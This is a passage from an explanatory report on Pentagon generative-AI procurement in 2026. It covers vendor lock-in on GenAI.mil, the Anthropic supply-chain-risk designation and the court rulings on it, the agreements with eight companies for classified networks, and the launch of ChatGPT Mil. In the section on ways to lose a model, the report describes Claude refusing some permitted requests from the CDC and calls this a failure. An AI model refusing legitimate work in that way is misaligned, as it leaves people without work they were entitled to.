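There does not appear to be a direct way to move an agent made in Google's tool into ChatGPT or Grok. Google Cloud's instructions cover using, editing, sharing, scheduling and deleting an agent, but not exporting one. Users can share an agent only within their own organisation. The battalion clerk also could not switch the agent to another model, because the tool offers only Gemini.

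The clerk would have to rebuild the agent by copying the instructions by hand, finding the original template and reports, and loading everything into the new vendor's equivalent, such as a custom GPT in ChatGPT. The clerk would then need to test it again, because a different model may follow the same instructions differently. For an agent this simple, the job is annoying but not very difficult.

Saved chats are easier to carry over as text than as working conversations. Google's import tool moves chats from rival products only into Gemini, and it is unavailable to anyone signed in with a work account, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The tool transfers only text, leaving behind project files and any images and documents that the other product generated, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*.

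People leaving Gemini for ChatGPT could try uploading their exported conversations to a new chat as a file, which Cal Poly, a California university, suggests to people moving between two ChatGPT accounts. The model can then use the old text to answer questions, but the conversations are no longer separate threads that users can resume.

Leaving ChatGPT later could be just as awkward. Cal Poly tells its users that they cannot move custom GPTs between accounts. In the ordinary university edition, custom GPTs will stop working on 11 December 2026 unless their owners convert them to plugins, according to the University of Maine System's *Choose Between Transfer and Export for Your ChatGPT Account*. That deadline may not apply to ChatGPT Mil, but it shows that a vendor can force customers to rebuild their tools even if they stay with it.

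These instructions are all for commercial or university editions. The department may have negotiated something better for GenAI.mil, but it did not mention this in its August releases.

### What rebuilding might cost

If a tenth of the 103,000 agents are worth keeping and each takes four hours to rebuild and test, the work on those 10,300 agents would take about 41,000 hours. That is about 20 years of work for one person at 2,080 hours a year. The one-tenth share and the four hours are purely illustrative assumptions.

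If rebuilding an agent takes one hour instead of four, and the other assumptions stay the same, the total falls to 10,300 hours, or about five working years. One hour might be enough for an agent made of a page of instructions and two files, and a lot of what people could build on the portal that spring was that simple.

Both totals are small for the department, since even 41,000 hours is less than a minute for each of the 3 million people with access. The real total may be a few times higher, because the number of agents had at least doubled by June if "hundreds of thousands" is accurate. Even so, the work of rebuilding agents would not by itself tie the department to Google.

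The calculation leaves out work that is harder to estimate, such as reconnecting software that uses the API, replacing a shared service like GAMECHANGER and retraining staff. Google had been running training sessions and office hours on Gemini with CDAO, so many people first learned to use AI at work on Gemini. The work would also fall unevenly, because it depends on how many agents an office has. At four hours per agent, an office with 30 would lose three working weeks of one person's time.

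With three products running side by side, an office can also rebuild its most useful agents first and keep the old ones going until the new ones work. If Gemini disappeared at three weeks' notice, as NIPRGPT did, the office would have to rebuild them all at once while competing with other offices for help. This would be much easier if it had kept the agents' instructions and reference files outside Gemini. Otherwise, someone would have to remember what each agent was supposed to do, and the person who built it may have moved to another post.

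## Claude and the danger of relying on one vendor

Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks while GenAI.mil had only Gemini. In February 2026, a dispute over how the military could use Claude ended with an order to remove it, one day before the United States went to war with Iran. The department had no substitute ready on those networks. Officials now cite that experience as a reason for wanting several vendors.

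### How Claude got there first

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the arrangement. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Palantir was the partner that brought Claude onto the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

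Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months. A rival that started later would presumably have faced a similar wait. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) summarises a March 2026 podcast in which Michael gave another reason. He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while other AI companies had done less to send engineers to work alongside customers. None of these accounts mentions a decision to have only one model on the classified networks; Claude seems to have arrived first, and nobody had installed another.

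### Why Claude never reached GenAI.mil

In the autumn of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The contract was the main obstacle. Security approval was probably less of a problem, since Claude had been authorised for work at IL5 since June. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

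Both restrictions had applied to the department's use of Claude from the start, and they had little to do with what people do on the portal. One source told Axios that the all-lawful-uses standard was hardly relevant to unclassified work, because people there would be making PowerPoint slides, not autonomous weapons. The surveillance limit could have mattered more, since an analyst could sort through purchased data about Americans on an unclassified system. But the department wanted one standard everywhere, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

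### What each side wanted

Neither side proposed letting the military use Claude illegally. They disagreed about uses that the law allows and Anthropic's terms would forbid.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic's case on surveillance was about gaps in the law. It is generally legal for an official to read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's posts and compile a file on each person, a possibility legislators may never have considered. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that he described the two limits as covering "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

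The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders set the limits on military force, and that a software supplier should not add its own. In its statement on the designation, which O'Brien and Toropin quoted, it refused to let any vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Officials also thought it unworkable to argue with a company over individual uses, before or after the fact.

This second objection has some merit. Suppose a commander wants Claude to help defend a base against a swarm of drones when piloted aircraft may be nearby. Military lawyers would decide whether the Pentagon's standard allows that, but under Anthropic's terms they would also have to decide whether it counted as lethal autonomous warfare, and they might feel obliged to ask the company. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them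 in real time to get an exception. Lin treated the same exchange as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that a supplier of critical technology creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the government's side. The argument is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker one for what the government did next. The department was always free to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

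### From the Venezuela raid to the ban

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, according to Michael, and both Palantir and the Pentagon took the question as a possible threat to their access.

Anthropic called the inquiry routine and denied that an executive had raised concerns. But it gave an appeals court press reports saying that it had raised concerns with Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The purpose of the inquiry remains unclear. However, Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the military from using Claude, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use. So the threat was probably smaller than the Pentagon feared.

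Michael said on the podcast that he began to worry that in the next operation the software might go down, or one of its guardrails (built-in limits on what it will do) might trigger a refusal while troops were at risk. He took this to Hegseth, and it became "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", who saw how dependent they were on one company. The argument over contract terms was already months old by then, but the raid apparently made it more serious.

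Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second implies that the country cannot do without it.

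Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already used it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Lin saw this as a sign that the security concerns were a pretext. Officials may also have been using the designation as leverage, but under either explanation they still wanted Claude.

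### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. The ruling in late August settled only one case, and the Pentagon won the other a month later.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
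| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends it | 8 April: court leaves it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge finds it unlawful | 25 September: court upholds it, 2–1 |
| Status in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. It also cannot see what users type.

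The government then argued instead that the danger was what Anthropic might put into a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings outsiders cannot readily inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also ruled against Hegseth's boycott and the agencies that had carried out Trump's order.

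The law in the D.C. case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant, even if noble. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the department cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

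Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for deceptive or subversive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. If the majority's reading survives, her warning applies to every vendor on GenAI.mil. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, so other companies have good reason not to risk a designation.

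On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

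The government had appealed Lin's March order, but the two sides had that appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There seem to be no reports of a settlement or of an appeal against the August ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November.

Claude is unlikely to join GenAI.mil while the second designation stands. Even if Anthropic wins all its legal challenges, the department may still choose other vendors, as Lin made clear.

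### Four ways to lose a model

A department that relies on one vendor can lose its model through an outage, a refusal by the model, the vendor's withdrawal or the department's own decision to ban the vendor. Michael's podcast account was about the first two, but the military lost Claude because of the ban.

Neither Lin nor Michael reports that an outage ever cut off Claude on military systems. Claude Gov ran on systems that the department and its contractors used, so a failure at Anthropic might not have affected it, but a failure of the underlying cloud could have. In that case, a second model would help only if it ran on a different cloud, so having three vendors on a portal may offer less protection than it appears to.

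In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The refusals were still a failure, and a second model that accepted the same requests would have been useful.

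The limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. An anonymous source told Axios that the company could see enough to be confident that the military was following its policies, but undisputed evidence in court showed that Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used the model. Claude might still have answered an officer whose request broke the rule on surveillance.

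Anthropic never withdrew Claude from the military, but it refused the terms that would have put the model on GenAI.mil, so the portal never had it. A vendor could also withdraw more slowly, by leaving its existing model in place and supplying no new ones. After a year, the military would be using an outdated product. The D.C. Circuit's remark about amber fits this danger, which applies equally to Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI.

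The president and the defence secretary imposed the ban, and the government also chose to close NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot. Having several vendors does not prevent such decisions, but it makes them less disruptive and may therefore make them more likely. When Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, this was true of its unclassified systems but not yet of its classified ones.

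### Taking Claude out

On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The order, which also applied to defence contractors' contracts, set a deadline of about 1 September, close to the end of Trump's six-month period.

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI helped identify potential targets. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was contradicting itself by forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it. The department could reasonably answer that removing a tool overnight in wartime might be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months. But that answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was an urgent threat.

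The war also helped the department in court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It gave little weight to one company's financial losses and did not want judges managing how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. GSA told agencies that USAi, its AI service for the federal government, would suspend Anthropic's models immediately. If Claude had been one of several models on GenAI.mil, the department could presumably have removed it just as quickly, although users would have lost whatever they had built with it.

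On the classified networks, Claude was often built into other companies' products. Suppose an intelligence office uses a contractor's software that sends reports to Claude to be summarised. To replace Claude, the contractor has to connect a different model and check whether its summaries are good enough. The new model also needs approval for the secure network. According to Lin, each new version of Claude had to replace the old one completely rather than update it in place, and cloud providers and the department ran security tests and evaluations before approving it for operations. A rival's model would probably need at least as much testing.

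Trade associations told the court that some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts, that partnerships were frozen, and that workflows were "thrown into disarray". The associations supported Anthropic's case, so they had an interest in stressing the harm, but nothing about the technical work makes their description implausible.

The department seems to have switched vendors one system at a time. On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order and months after Maven had moved, Michael estimated that the work was about 90% complete. The October target was at least a month past the original deadline. Lin's order of 26 March may have reduced the pressure, since it suspended much of what the government had announced, but it did not stop the department from switching vendors on its own initiative, and the department continued to do so.

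Forecasts of the disruption varied. In February, a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single AI vendor for any part of its work. A big contractor has reasons to play down disruption, but if the statement was accurate, Lockheed was already using alternatives before it needed them, and the Pentagon was not. The department does not appear to have published what its switch cost or how much work it delayed, so it is hard to tell whether the official was right.

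Having other vendors also doesn't help when one company has something the others lack. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Defense One reported that Michael himself spoke of a "Mythos moment" for cybersecurity. The government still wanted Anthropic's model even though it had several other AI suppliers by then.

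### Did the dispute cause the multi-vendor policy?

The dispute with Anthropic did not lead the Pentagon to use several vendors on GenAI.mil, because the four contracts and the plan for several models predate the Venezuela raid. The talks with Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 were part of that plan. The dispute made the portal less diverse by removing one of the four vendors the department had planned to include.

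The claim is more plausible for the classified networks, where Claude had no rival until the dispute. After the ban, Michael turned to OpenAI and xAI and tried to bring in Google. He said on the podcast that he wanted all of them on identical terms "because I need redundancy". However, Axios had reported in February that the department was already negotiating with all three about classified work, and that the dispute made those talks more urgent. The dispute therefore sped up an expansion already under way. By May, the department had agreements with eight companies, and Michael promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model".

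Michael's account also calls for some caution. He told the "whoa" story on 6 March, the day after the Pentagon announced the formal designation, when he had every reason to present the break as prudent. If the leadership's main worry in January had been dependence on one company, the natural remedy would have been to install a second model before deciding what to do about the first. Instead, the department banned Claude before any replacement was working on its classified systems. Perhaps officials thought six months would be enough to replace it. But the courts' explanations fit that order of events better than a search for redundancy does. Lin attributed the break to anger at public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit attributed it to a refused contract term.

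Some of the clearest evidence that the department wanted several vendors for bargaining power, as well as spare capacity, comes from Axios. It reported that one side in the dispute, presumably the Pentagon, acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Requiring companies to accept all lawful uses also limits the department's redundancy, since a company that refuses can't serve as a backup.

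## The agreements with eight companies for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The agreements are separate from GenAI.mil, and the department meant them to end its dependence on a single model for classified work. But only three of the eight companies (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) make models that closely rival Claude. Several of the others supply the machines that such models run on.

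### What the department announced

The list included seven companies that morning, and hours later Michael's office posted on X that Oracle had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover IL6, for information up to secret, and IL7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their products "for lawful operational use". This wording is close to the "all lawful uses" standard that Anthropic refused. The word "operational" might narrow the permitted uses, but the department did not explain what it adds.

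In its May release, the department also promised to "continue to build an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". On 31 August, an unnamed official repeated this promise word for word to Vincent about GenAI.mil, although it was first written about other networks. The release came within nine weeks of the department's ban on Claude. Michael connected the ban to vendor lock on the day of the release, telling CNBC that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

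The department named no models, prices or dates. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. But Breaking Defense reported that all eight companies' AI now had approval for both levels. DefenseScoop, in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), could not establish whether they all had authorisation, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. DefenseScoop's more cautious account is more likely to be right, because the department wrote only that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products.

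Some of the agreements predated the announcement. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced about two months earlier, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. xAI and Google had also reached theirs before the announcement. Nvidia and Reflection were newcomers, but Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified settings for years, and AP could not tell whether the announcement changed much for them.

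### Why this is not GenAI.mil

An officer who drafts a supply plan with Gemini on GenAI.mil can't paste in a secret annex, even though Google has an agreement covering secret networks. To work on the annex with AI, the officer would have to use a computer on the secret network and whatever AI product the department had installed there.

Press accounts have often confused these agreements with GenAI.mil. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the companies' products would be available through GenAI.mil. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), citing Defense One, described the portal as already hosting seven of the companies at IL6 and IL7. That can't be right, since the department did not announce ChatGPT and Grok on the portal until 31 August, and then only at IL5. The mistake is understandable because the May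 release moves straight from the classified networks to a paragraph about how many people use GenAI.mil.

The department wants to take the portal to higher classification levels. Around the time of the May announcement, Mapes said his office would modernise GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7", as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). On 30 June, Stanley made a weaker commitment, saying the department was "looking at" higher classification levels. The department doesn't seem to have announced a classified version since.

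A classified GenAI.mil would have fewer users than the current one. Mapes spoke of giving more models to anyone with a Common Access Card, the department's standard identity card, but secret work also requires a clearance and access to the right network.

### What the eight companies supply

Michael sorted the companies into makers of proprietary models, makers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. Nvidia is best known for a fourth product, the chips that most AI runs on.

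A company with a proprietary model keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, private. The developer of an open-weight model, often loosely called open source, publishes the weights so that customers can run and modify their own copies. The department did not disclose which products it will get from each company, so the table below is based on what the companies generally sell.

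| Layer | Companies | If one of them stopped supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | The department might keep the installed version but would get no new ones |
| Open-weight models | Nvidia, Reflection | The department could keep its copy and hire another firm to adapt it |
| Chips | Nvidia | Installed chips would keep working, but adding capacity would be harder |
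| Cloud hosting | Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Google | Every model on that cloud would need a new home |

Open-weight models offer the best protection against a vendor withdrawing, though the department would still depend on someone to train the next version. Michael also wants them because, according to AP, he sees them as an "American alternative" to China's openly available systems.

Reflection was an odd choice as a backup. AP described it as a maker of open-source models, but Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth that the company had not yet publicly released a model. She cited a news report from the day of the announcement. Officials may have seen a private version or been betting on a future product.

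Reflection's backers include Nvidia, which is also on the list. Another backer is 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, as Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. Warren asked whether any official had discussed the award with Trump Jr. or his representatives, but she did not present evidence that anyone had.

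Under the agreements, an office that used Claude to summarise intelligence reports has three obvious replacements and perhaps a fourth, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Oracle's cloud can't summarise reports by itself, though it may be essential for running the replacement.

### How alike the models are

Users seem to notice differences even among the three close rivals. In September, Michael told reporters that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, according to Vincent. But he was defending his own decision, and in May Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they considered Anthropic's tools superior and were reluctant to give them up. Rand Waldron, the Oracle vice president, expects the differences to last, with separate models for jobs such as writing code, managing supplies and choosing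 targets.

At a conference earlier in the year, however, Michael said the department needed "ideally all options, and then maybe you narrow them over time", because the models "may all converge", Breaking Defense reported. If they do, switching between them will become easier. But if the department then drops vendors, it could again depend on one or two companies.

People also have to adjust to a new model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called swapping models "simple". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more worried about what happens after the swap. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check, and they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

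Kahn told DefenseScoop that having several models helps with this, because users can compare the models' answers and see that the systems behave differently. That is a good argument for keeping a second model in regular use, since people can't learn a backup's faults in advance if they only start using it when the first model fails.

### Two models on one cloud

If an intelligence office keeps a second company's model as a backup but runs it on the same cloud as the first, an outage of that cloud will stop both models.

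Suppose, for illustration, that each model is down 1% of the time because of its own faults, each cloud is down 0.5% of the time, and all these failures are independent. With one model, the office has no service when either the model or the cloud is down, which is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995) = 1.495% of the time. With two models on one cloud, it has no service when the cloud is down or both models are down, which is 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 0.51% of the time. With two models on separate clouds, it has no service only when each model is unavailable because of its own faults or its cloud's, which is 0.01495², or about 0.02% of the time.

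| Arrangement | Share of time without any model | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.495% | 131 |
| Two models on one cloud | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three models on one cloud | 0.50% | 44 |
| Two models on two clouds | 0.02% | 2 |

The second model is well worth having, but the third prevents less than an hour of downtime a year because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the cloud. Moving the second model to another cloud prevents about 43 hours. The department has not published which models run on which clouds, so outsiders can't work out how many independent systems it has.

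Software can also be a shared point of failure. Maven users now reach both ChatGPT and Grok through Palantir's system, so if Maven goes down, they lose access to both models even if the models are on different clouds. Palantir is not one of the eight companies, so the number of companies does not reflect this dependence.

A political or commercial dispute with one company can affect other vendors in the same way. Google supplies both a model and a cloud, and the department could lose both in a dispute with the company. Any other vendor's model on Google's cloud would then have to move, even if that vendor had a good relationship with the Pentagon.

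### From 18 months to under three

In its May article, Reuters also reported that the military had cut the time it takes to bring AI companies onto secret and top-secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months. If this is true, the department could treat companies that aren't yet on those systems as realistic replacements.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Reuters attributed the claim to "newer AI entrants" without naming a company or giving start and finish dates. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) repeated the figures two days later but credited Reuters, so it is not an independent source.

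The timing is another reason for caution. Reuters reported that the companies made these statements after the break with Anthropic, and the article appeared only nine weeks after Hegseth announced the designation. Any company that began the process after the break and had finished by then took at most nine weeks. Some of the entrants may have started earlier, or they may have been repeating a schedule officials had promised them.

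It is also unclear which steps the companies were measuring. A vendor may need a facility clearance, accreditation for its system, a contract, and engineering work to connect the model to the network. The old figure matches the 18 months Anthropic's facility clearance took. If the new figure covers only the security review of a model on a cloud the department has already approved, the two figures measure different things, and the improvement is smaller than it looks.

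Other officials and experts described a much slower system. On 30 June, two months after the Reuters article, Stanley said accreditation could take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date (Edwards). Kahn told Scientific American that changing software inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. They may not have been describing the fast track for frontier models, so the claim could still be true for a few favoured companies.

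The move off Claude provides a rough check on these figures. OpenAI accepted classified use on 27 February, and on 10 September Michael said the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, the department had a replacement running on Maven within about four and a half months. That is far less than 18 months, but it doesn't confirm the figure of three, and the department was treating this job as urgent.

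Whether the speed is welcome depends on where the department saved the time. Stanley said generative AI could do much of the compliance paperwork that people now type by hand, and the department is testing AI agents for this. Cutting paperwork or waiting time does little harm, but cutting the security tests would make the backup harder to trust, even if it was installed sooner.

### The same terms for every vendor

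Michael wanted all vendors on identical terms so that any of them could replace another. In February, while Anthropic was still under consideration, he said of the four companies with 2025 contracts, "We want all four of them." He said each had to accept the same principle of all lawful uses (Defense One (2026)).

Suppose an office uses one model to analyse location data that the government bought from a commercial broker, and the backup vendor's contract forbids this use. If the first model fails, the office can't switch to the second even though it still works, so it has only one vendor for this job despite having two for most of its work.

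However, this applies only to jobs that a restriction affects. Kahn called the Pentagon "a world of paper" and expected models to help mostly with work such as forms, briefing packets and talking points. A vendor that refused to support mass surveillance or autonomous weapons could still be a backup for that work. Redundancy is therefore a good reason to have two unrestricted vendors for the contested jobs, but a weak reason to exclude a restricted vendor from other work.

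Critics saw the demand for equal terms as a way to make companies give up their safeguards. Common Cause (2026), an American advocacy group, argued in a letter shortly before Anthropic's deadline that the Pentagon had made an example of the company, and that all the other frontier companies had already complied. The second claim was slightly premature. Axios had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on unclassified systems, but OpenAI had not yet accepted terms for classified ones. Warren wrote in July that the department appeared to be using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic into dropping its limits.

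If every vendor has to grant the same permissions, no company can insist on stricter safeguards and still win the work, so its rivals have no commercial reason to match those safeguards, at least for this customer. Competition might not protect safeguards either, because the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions and would presumably favour the company that asked for the fewest. Common terms could therefore protect safeguards, provided that they included some.

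Altman seems to have had this in mind when, at the time of OpenAI's deal, he asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was willing to write OpenAI's "red lines" into the contract, including bans on using its AI for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. So Altman and Michael both favoured equal terms, and the disagreement is over what limits those terms should contain.

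The strength of OpenAI's limits is disputed. One expert quoted in Warren's letter to the companies thought the government could "drive a truck through" the qualifications in the surveillance clause. OpenAI then tightened the contract's limits to cover surveillance with commercially obtained data, after employees publicly criticised the deal and many people uninstalled ChatGPT, according to Palazzolo in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action*. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned that week over the same issues.

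This episode weakens the claim that equal terms end all competition over safeguards, because consumers and staff can still punish a company whose terms they dislike. That pressure is probably weaker on a company like Oracle, which sells mostly to businesses.

It isn't clear that Michael got identical terms. A person familiar with one of the agreements told AP that it called for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for uses consistent with constitutional rights. Google's deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. These provisions could come from the same standard contract or from different ones. The promise to respect constitutional rights may add little, since the military has to do that anyway.

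### Senator Warren's letters

On 6 July 2026, Warren wrote to Hegseth and to the chief executives of seven of the companies. She had written to the eighth, OpenAI, in March. She asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and the reasons for any differences. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic in February. If it had, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic lost the work simply for insisting on limits.

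She asked Hegseth what safeguards the contracts contained on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and whether they allowed "incidental" surveillance of people who were not the target. She also asked whether he planned to change the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Warren (2026) asked the companies whether they could stop a particular use if their safety staff thought it crossed a red line. It also asked how much their cleared employees could see of what people typed into a classified system and what came out. Those employees may be able to see very little, as was the case at Anthropic.

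Warren also asked Hegseth how the department chooses a model for each use and how it tests the accuracy of different providers' models against each other. These questions got less attention than the ones about weapons, but they matter a lot for vendor lock-in. Without such tests, an office can't know whether a backup model is good enough until it has to rely on it.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had already sent questions in March to companies that had reportedly accepted "any lawful use", and asked for answers by 3 April (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Warren set a deadline of 20 July and urged the companies to publish their contracts in full (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). Neither the department nor the seven companies appear to have published a reply to her, though they may have answered privately.

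## ChatGPT Mil: from agreement to approved product

ChatGPT Mil launched on GenAI.mil 203 days after the department announced it, even though OpenAI already had a contract and the work was unclassified. At launch it ran an older model than the one OpenAI was supplying to civilian agencies, and officials cited no tests showing which jobs it does better than Gemini.

### February to August

The Department of War announced the deal on 9 February 2026 in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The announcement gave no launch date and, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* pointed out, didn't address data leaks or factual errors. According to Tucker, work on a version that could handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) began only that month, so OpenAI's June 2025 contract had apparently not yet produced anything ready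 to install.

Some February coverage made ChatGPT sound closer to release on the portal than it was. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described the site as "now deploying ChatGPT". OpenAI wrote of "joining the other frontier AI labs" there, although Google's model was the only one on the portal at the time.

On 16 June, Mohammed Husain, OpenAI's strategic delivery lead for cyber, told a conference that the product was going live "extremely soon". The early-July date slipped by about eight weeks, and neither side seems to have explained why. Security testing is the most likely reason. A shortage of computing power may also have contributed, since the product had to be ready for 3 million people and, as Konkel and Kelley reported, Husain said that government agencies were eager for more computing power.

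The delay probably had little effect on users while Gemini was working. In its February announcement, the department reported 100% uptime for the portal since launch. But if the portal had lost Gemini that spring, it would have had no model.

The 29 weeks are also hard to reconcile with the figure of under three months that Reuters reported for classified networks, because ChatGPT took more than twice as long to reach a less sensitive system. Both figures could be right if officials treated the classified work as urgent and the portal as routine. In that case, a replacement for Gemini might arrive faster in an emergency than ChatGPT did.

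### How the department approves a model

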